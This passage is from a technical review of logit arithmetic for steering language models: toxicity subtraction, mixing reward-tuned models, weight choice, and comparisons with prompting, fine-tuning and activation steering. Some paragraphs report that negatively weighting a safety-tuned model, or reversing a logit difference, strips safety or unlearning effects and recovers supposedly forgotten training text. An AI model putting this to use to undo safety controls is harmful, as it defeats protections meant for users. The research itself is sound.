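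Dividing by the total weight Λ amplifies negative weights. If the target has weight 1 and a model prompted to be toxic has weight −0.6, the total is 0.4, and dividing by it gives 2.5 times the target's log-probabilities minus 1.5 times the toxic model's. This is ordinary logit arithmetic with the target as expert and α = 1.5. The division also means that strengthening one control weakens the others. With three terms of equal weight, each has a third of the total. Doubling one weight raises its share to a half and cuts the others to a quarter each, so a user who asks for more cheerfulness also gets less simplicity.

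The sum can also include a classifier. If C(v) is the probability that the text has some attribute once token v is added, the classifier's term is λ log C(v). Running the classifier on the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the method runs it only on the most likely tokens and gives all the others the classifier's score for the text so far.

The union operator is for cases where a text should draw on two distributions without every word having to suit both:

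union(Q₁, Q₂)(v) ∝ max(Q₁(v), Q₂(v)).

Suppose a word has a probability of 20% under an "alien" prompt and 0.01% under a "human" one. An equal-weight product gives it about 0.4% before renormalising. The union gives it 20% before renormalising and at least 10% after.

Its most successful use was in subtraction. Dekoninck and colleagues reduced toxicity with the formula

target − λ × union(toxic, target).

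If the toxic prompt doesn't make a word more likely, the maximum is the target's own probability, and the word's weight doesn't change. For every other word, the formula subtracts λ/(1 − λ) times the increase in log-probability. At λ = 0.96 that factor is 24, so a word that is 10% more likely under the toxic prompt keeps only a tenth of its weight, and a word that is twice as likely keeps almost none. Eldan and Russinovich used the same one-sided rule to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter.

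The team tested this in 2023 by having models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. The table shows average toxicity according to Perspective API and perplexity under the unsteered model.

| Method | Llama-2-13B toxicity | Perplexity | Pythia-12B toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 22.9 |
| Classifier (FUDGE) | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 24.4 |
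| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.6 | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 32.4 |
| Union, λ = 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 22.9 |
| Union and classifier | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 23.9 |

Combining the union with the classifier worked best on both models, although the advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged the outputs. In its comparisons for Llama, the combination won 43% of the time and plain subtraction won 35%. Both controls had the same aim, so they must overlap a great deal. Counting the overlap twice does little harm here because it only pushes the output further in the direction the user wants.

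A second experiment combined different attributes. One formula mixed prompts for happiness, simplicity, sports and general helpfulness, and another mixed formality, simplicity, helpfulness and a classifier for educational content. The team changed one weight at a time while a Llama 2 chat model answered 1,000 instructions. Each attribute became more common as its weight rose, almost in proportion to its share of the total. The exception was sports, which rose sharply once its weight passed 1 because the formula then began to subtract ordinary helpfulness. The highest perplexity was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the individual prompts. At the strongest classifier setting, the model occasionally replaced real words with invented ones. Someone combining controls most needs to know how changing one attribute's weight affects the others, such as how increasing happiness affects simplicity,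 but the results only show how each attribute responds to its own weight.

Using several controls doesn't have to multiply the running time. The team's version of speculative sampling uses part of the formula to propose several tokens, then uses the remaining terms to check them all at once. The acceptance rule ensures that the final text follows the full formula. With four models in the sum, this cut the time per token from 97 milliseconds to between 43 and 46.

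### Mixing models tuned for different rewards

Sometimes the aim is a compromise between goals rather than a text with every attribute. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with several models, each tuned from the same reference model for a different reward r_i. Their method, multi-objective decoding, mixes the models' logits with weights w_i that add up to one.

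For perfectly tuned models, this is exactly right over whole replies. Each model's distribution is P_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β), up to a constant. Raising each to the power w_i and multiplying gives

P_ref(y) × exp(Σ w_i r_i(y) / β),

which is the optimum for the weighted reward at the same KL penalty. Overlap does no damage because the goal is itself a weighted sum. If two rewards both favour "Dear" by 2 nats, an equal mixture also favours it by 2 nats, as the average reward requires.

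The guarantee has several conditions.

- The models must share a reference. They must also share β, because a model tuned with half the penalty would have twice the influence its weight implies.
- The penalty must preserve information about every reply. KL divergence does, but some other measures of distance don't. Suppose there is no penalty, one model always gives reply A and another always gives reply B. Reply C might be a good compromise and D a poor one, or the other way round, and nothing in the two models' outputs would reveal which.
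- Training must come close to the optimum. If no reply's log-probability is off by more than L, and no model is further than C from the reference in KL divergence, the mixture falls short of the best possible value by at most 2e^C × L. At C = 1 that is about 5 times L, but at C = 5 it is about 300 times L.

The guarantee also concerns whole replies, but in practice the method picks the most probable token at each step. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results worse.

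They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows the average scores from the three reward models. The last row averages the models' parameters instead of their logits.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
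| Tuned for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Equal mix of logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Equal mix of parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Mixing logits beat mixing parameters by 12.8%, a result Shi and colleagues emphasise, but the humour model alone had a much higher average than either mixture. For each of the ten mixed weightings they tried, one of the single models had a higher weighted total than the mixture of logits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose objective also subtracts a KL penalty, because the single models may have moved further from the reference. But someone who cares only about the total could do better by choosing one model. The advantage of mixing is balance, since the two mixtures are the only rows in the table with no negative score.

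### Choosing the weights

Every extra control adds a weight to choose. Trying five values for each of three controls takes 125 combinations. *ECO Decoding* (2025) recalculates each weight at every step, based on how uncertain the language model and the attribute classifiers are.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose the weights to protect whichever objective is doing worst. Suppose one continuation scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 5 for each. The first has the higher weighted score if the weights are equal, but the second does if the weights are 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness.

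Their method doesn't add logits. It works on short blocks of text:

1. The reference model writes 16 possible next blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. For every block and objective, a trained value function V_g predicts the reward of the finished reply.
3. The method finds the weights w_g, adding up to one, that minimise the average of exp(λ Σ w_g V_g) over the blocks. These are the weights that make the available choices look worst.
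4. It keeps the block with the highest weighted value and starts again.

A large λ puts nearly all the weight on the worst objective, while a small one keeps the weights nearly equal.

The team tested the method with Gemma-2-2B on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored the two separately, and a reply won only if its lower score beat the lower score of the unsteered model's reply. The method won 59.1% of the time, barely more than the 57.6% for equal weights. Its advantage was larger when measured by the reward models that the value functions had learned to predict, but that test is less independent. Both methods were about ten times slower than ordinary generation.

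### Correcting for overlap

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, identify overlap between attributes as the main fault of adding controls. Their example is a conflict, not double counting. A model prompted to sound like a child also tends to be informal, so adding it to a "formal" model weakens the formality. They propose multiplying each attribute's log-probability by a coefficient that varies from word to word. In their experiments it is

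c = 2 + e^(−p),

where p is the probability that the attribute's own model gives the word.

This coefficient doesn't account for overlap between attributes because it depends on only one at a time. "Dear" would get the same coefficient for politeness whether or not formality also favoured it. The derivation starts with a term that involves the other attributes, but an approximation removes it. The coefficient also varies little, from 3 for very unlikely words to about 2.4 for words that are certain. Its main effect is probably to penalise unlikely words more heavily, much as a lower temperature does.

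The results are consistent with that explanation. The team had Llama-2-7B continue film reviews using two prompts, one for positive tone and one against toxicity, and deliberately put a hint of negative tone in the second. Averaged over ten ratios of the two strengths, the positive-tone score was 0.533 with plain addition and 0.556 with the correction. Perplexity changed far more, falling from 15.5 to 6.6, but a lower temperature would also reduce it. With a third, child-like prompt, the correction raised the tone score by about 0.024. The tables for these tests don't include toxicity, so they don't show whether the toxicity control still worked.

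Yang and colleagues also measured double counting directly, by changing the hint in the second prompt so that it agreed with the first. Plain addition then raised the intended tone by 0.58 percentage points for positive reviews and 0.69 for negative ones, compared with about 0.19 points for both with the correction. The difference is in the expected direction, but individual results varied by more than a point either way, and a slight hint in a prompt was probably too weak a test.

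In another experiment, the team combined prompts for low toxicity, positive tone and fluency. With Llama-2-7B, toxicity was 0.159, compared with 0.199 under Dekoninck and colleagues' union formula. With Pythia-12B and MPT-7B, toxicity was slightly higher than under the union formula.

### Does the order matter?

The order in which controls are applied doesn't matter in a plain sum, and Dekoninck and colleagues rely on this when they evaluate the terms of a formula in whatever order is fastest. Order can matter when there is a plausibility cut-off. If the cut-off comes first, it can remove an unlikely word such as "Sorry" before a safety control can raise its score. If the safety control comes first, the word may remain.

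*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tests combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, and finds that order also substantially changes the results of these methods, which alter the model itself. Unlearning was especially hard in a model that had already been compressed. Order could also matter when someone distils one logit control into the target's weights before adding the next, or handles unlearning requests one after another.

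### Safety alongside other controls

Most of these experiments combined two to four controls. Son and colleagues combined up to ten objectives, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life, but did so by choosing between blocks of text. The score on the lowest-scoring objective fell as they added objectives, both with their method and with equal weights.

Shi and colleagues came closest to testing a safety control alongside others in a sum of logits. They combined a 7B model tuned for code with two 13B models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. The three models don't share a reference model, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

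| Model or weights (code, safety, quality) | Coding | Toxic replies | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7% | 5.0% | 33.0% | 49.1% |
| Safety model | 26.2% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 48.3% |
| Quality model | 27.4% | 1.1% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0% | 0.01% | 48.5% | 55.7% |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4% | 0.63% | 49.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1% | 0.58% | 44.0% | 53.0% |

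The mixtures remained largely safe, and the last combination beat the code model on every measure. But the equal mixture of all three models was worse at coding than any of them alone. Without the quality model, an equal mixture of the other two scored 36.6% on coding. Combining models can therefore damage an ability that each of them has, and a user who checked only toxicity and reasoning would have missed the drop in coding.

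Equal weights can also improve other objectives but reduce safety, as Son and colleagues found with five objectives on the UltraFeedback dataset. A safety control is also easy to reverse. When Shi and colleagues gave a weight of −4 to a model tuned for safety and a weight of 5 to one tuned for better answers, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. The helpfulness score hardly changed, so a test of helpfulness alone would not have revealed the problem.

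No published study seems to have measured interference between safety controls systematically. A basic experiment would run the target with neither control, with each one alone, and with both, and measure both behaviours every time. Suppose the target refuses half of all harmful requests with neither control. A safety control alone raises this to 90%, multiplying the odds of refusal by nine, and a friendliness control alone lowers it to 40%, multiplying the odds by two thirds. If the effects simply combined, the odds with both would be six to one, a refusal rate of 86%. A measured rate of 70% would mean that the friendliness control weakens the safety control more than its separate effect suggests. Testing every combination takes four runs for two controls and 32 for five, even with only one weight for each control.

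## How does it compare with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering?

Prompting changes a model's input, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Activation steering adds a vector, usually a fixed one, to the values the model computes internally as it generates text. Logit arithmetic changes only the model's final output scores for each possible next token. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that research on activation steering mostly compares steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Studies that compare logit arithmetic with all three seem to be even rarer.

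### Access to the scores

The formula needs a score for every token from every model at every step. A developer who runs all the models has these scores, but a customer of a commercial model often doesn't. Huang and colleagues noticed in 2024 that providers had begun to restrict access to full logits. Merchant and Levy used GPT-4o-mini to judge their pictures because they needed probabilities, which GPT-5-nano and many other newer closed models don't expose. An interface that returns only the most probable tokens allows a partial version, as in the GPT-3 experiment with DExperts, but the method can't promote a token missing from the list.

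For many closed models, then, only the provider can use logit arithmetic. Activation steering needs even deeper access because it changes the model's internal activations, while a prompt works through any interface.

### Computation and delay

With a target model of N parameters and two auxiliary models of n parameters each, each token takes 2(N + 2n) operations instead of 2N, by the formula given earlier. For a 70-billion-parameter target and two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, that is 144 billion operations instead of 140 billion, about 3% more. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models on servers with eight GPUs, and the extra computing time stayed close to the formula. Larger auxiliaries add much more computation, and two the size of the target triple it.

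If the auxiliary models run on other chips at the same time as the target, the only delay they add comes from bringing the logits together. Merchant and Levy measured this delay at less than 0.1% of generation time for most combinations, and at 0.2–0.5% for targets below 20 billion parameters with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The operator still has to pay for the extra chips.

Activation steering takes less compute than logit arithmetic. *SEAL* (2025), which uses steering to shorten reasoning, computes the steering vector in advance and describes the overhead of adding it as negligible. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute during training but usually adds none when the model generates text.

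### Speculative sampling

When the models share hardware and run one after another, speculative sampling can recover much of the lost time, because a large model can check several tokens in one pass much faster than it can generate them one by one.

1. A cheap model proposes several tokens.
2. The expensive model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass.
3. Let q be a token's probability under the cheap model and p its probability under the expensive one. The method keeps the token if p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.
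4. At the first rejection, the method discards the remaining proposals. It draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to the excess.

For example, if the smaller model gives "thanks" a probability of 60% and the larger one gives it 45%, the method keeps a proposed "thanks" three times out of four. The finished text has exactly the same distribution as text from the larger model alone.

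Dekoninck and colleagues used speculative sampling, with part of their formula as the draft model. With one control added to Llama-2-13B-Chat, this reduced model calls per token from 2 to between 1.03 and 1.12, and time per token from about 49 milliseconds to between 30 and 33. The unsteered model took 25 milliseconds without speculative sampling. With three controls, the time was still nearly twice that of the unsteered model, so the paper's description of the overhead as marginal fits one control better than several. The speedup also shrinks as the weight rises, because the full formula then rejects more proposals.

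### Bridging two vocabularies

Subtracting logits between models with different vocabularies requires a mapping between their tokens. Merchant and Levy build this mapping once, before generation starts. They convert each auxiliary token to text and look for the same text in the target's vocabulary. If they find no match, they shorten the text until they do. One auxiliary token can also map to several longer target tokens, so the logit difference for "abcd" applies to "abcde" too.

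Using the finished map takes almost no time, but the match is crude. If the auxiliary vocabulary contains "pot" but not "potato", a control that makes "pot" less likely could also make "potato" less likely. This may partly explain why pairs from other model families did much worse at unlearning.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids matching tokens by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, which in English text is usually one letter. After "hypot", for instance, the method finds every valid way for the model's tokens to cover those letters, groups the results by the next letter and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then has probabilities for the same small set of bytes, so the formula works as usual.

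The method is slower than token-level arithmetic because it chooses one character at a time, and an English token in OLMo 2's vocabulary averages about 4.5 characters. It also renormalises after each byte, so its output may differ from that of token-level arithmetic. Still, the OLMo 2 pair raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 76.6%, far above the small tuned model's 51.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the small tuned model, at 33.5%.

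### Comparisons on style

In a study from January 2026, An and colleagues compared prompting with three methods that change logits. Their own method, the word bonus, favours words typical of the desired style. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the text had the intended property. The figures for reading level and politeness are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
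|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| Word bonus | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

DExperts beat prompting on politeness and toxicity but not on reading level. However, these results are weak evidence about prompting a modern chatbot, because the Llama models had no instruction tuning and so followed prompts poorly. The toxicity test also required toxic text in some cases and harmless text in others, and prompting scored 50% because it almost never produced the toxic text.

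The samples were probably small too. The percentages for reading level and politeness are consistent with 97 texts for prompting and 77 for DExperts. If those were the sample sizes, the 12-point gap on politeness could be due to chance. The gap was 22 points with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which is less likely to be chance. The reading-level result for DExperts looks odd at both model sizes because its agreement with the targets, corrected for chance, was exactly zero. That would happen if the judge put every text at the same level or if the test used only one target level.

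### Comparisons on reasoning

A newer experiment allows a comparison with all three alternatives. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) tried to reduce this checking in Qwen3-32B. They ran Qwen3-0.6B on the larger model's reasoning under two prompts, one asking for brevity and one for thoroughness, then added five times the difference between the two sets of logits to the larger model's logits.

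The table shows accuracy and the reduction in reasoning tokens on 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The fine-tuned model is a version of Qwen3-32B that another team trained with a length penalty.

| Method | Olympiad accuracy | Fewer tokens | Science accuracy | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.7% | – | 68.7% | – |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 68.7% | 25% | 67.7% | 40% |
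| Activation steering | 69.0% | 4% | 69.9% | 4% |
| Logit arithmetic | 69.0% | 27% | 66.3% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.7% | 53% | 65.5% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning and logit arithmetic | 63.4% | 73% | 63.8% | 77% |

Fine-tuning shortened the reasoning most but reduced accuracy more, especially on mathematics. Fine-tuning and logit arithmetic can complement each other. Adding logit arithmetic to the fine-tuned model made its reasoning much shorter still, with a loss of accuracy within the margin of error.

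Over all seven of Luo and Chen's benchmarks, logit arithmetic removed 31% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Prompting the same model removed about 25%. On two other models, prompting removed only 8% and 14%, compared with 25% and 40% for logit arithmetic, probably because those models followed the instruction less closely.

The shorter reasoning also more than offset the extra computation, which was about 4% per token. In a timing test on 14 problems, the average time fell from 156 seconds to 119, while the prompt reduced it to 138.

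Activation steering did poorly here, but Luo and Chen tested a simpler version than the published method, which learns its vector through additional training. Logit arithmetic was not always the best choice either. For an agent that wrote and repaired programs, it cut reasoning by 20% per turn and raised the pass rate by 2.0 points, but a rule that stopped the reasoning early cut it by 41% and raised the pass rate by 4.5 points.

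The comparison with fine-tuning is more mixed for unlearning. Direct fine-tuning better preserved answers about the invented authors the model was meant to remember for all four training objectives that Huang and colleagues tried, but the logit difference better preserved answers about general world facts for three of them.

### Why activation steering works unevenly

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied activation steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference in Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Such vectors often work on average, but on some inputs they have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

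Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for behaviours the model represents in a more complicated way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that separation predicts successful steering across several model families.

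Activation steering tends to do worse as the target behaviour gets more specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), it matched or beat prompting on the broadest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind on more detailed ones, and prompting was better overall. Steering can do very well on narrower tasks, though. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on how well they judged the logic of English arguments, with a penalty for being swayed by the content. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 with activation steering, 98.6 with fine-tuning and 81.7 when prompted to reason step by step.

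Logit arithmetic has an advantage over a fixed vector because it recalculates the adjustment for every token. In Luo and Chen's experiment, the small model's predictions under the two prompts differed about seven times as much after the correct answer first appeared as before. The method therefore acted mainly on the repeated checking and left most of the useful work unchanged.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that varying the strength of activation steering from token to token helps. This worked better than existing activation methods and compared well with prompting on two tests, though prompting remained better for complex instructions.

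Logit arithmetic may still work unevenly across inputs. Most studies of it report averages, which can hide inputs where it fails or backfires. None seems to be as detailed as Braun's study.

### A control that can be withdrawn

An operator can change the weight α from one request to the next without retraining or replacing the target model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Luo and Chen's method removed 23% of the reasoning tokens at α = 2.5, 29% at α = 5 and 36% at α = 10, though accuracy fell by 7.8 points at α = 10. At α = −5, the reasoning became 26% longer. The setting doesn't carry over to other auxiliary models, though. Replacing the 0.6B auxiliary model with a 1.7B one at α = 5 lowered accuracy by 22 points.

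Activation steering also has an adjustable strength, unlike prompting, and ordinary fine-tuning sets the strength during training.

Keeping the control separate also makes it easier to maintain several versions. Ten fine-tuned copies of a 70B model would take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while ten pairs of 1B models would take up about 40 gigabytes. Fine-tuning with LoRA removes much of this difference, because you only need to store the added parameters for each version.

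The drawback is that whoever runs the weights can remove the control. Huang and colleagues asked their steered model which genre an invented author wrote in, a fact it was supposed to have forgotten. At α = 1 it gave a fluent but wrong answer, mythology, while at α = 0.2 it gave the correct one, geology, word for word as in its training data. Reversing the same logit difference can also weaken safety training.

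When the weights are public, a system prompt or a steering vector is as easy to remove as logit arithmetic. Only further training, such as fine-tuning or distillation, makes the change part of the model.
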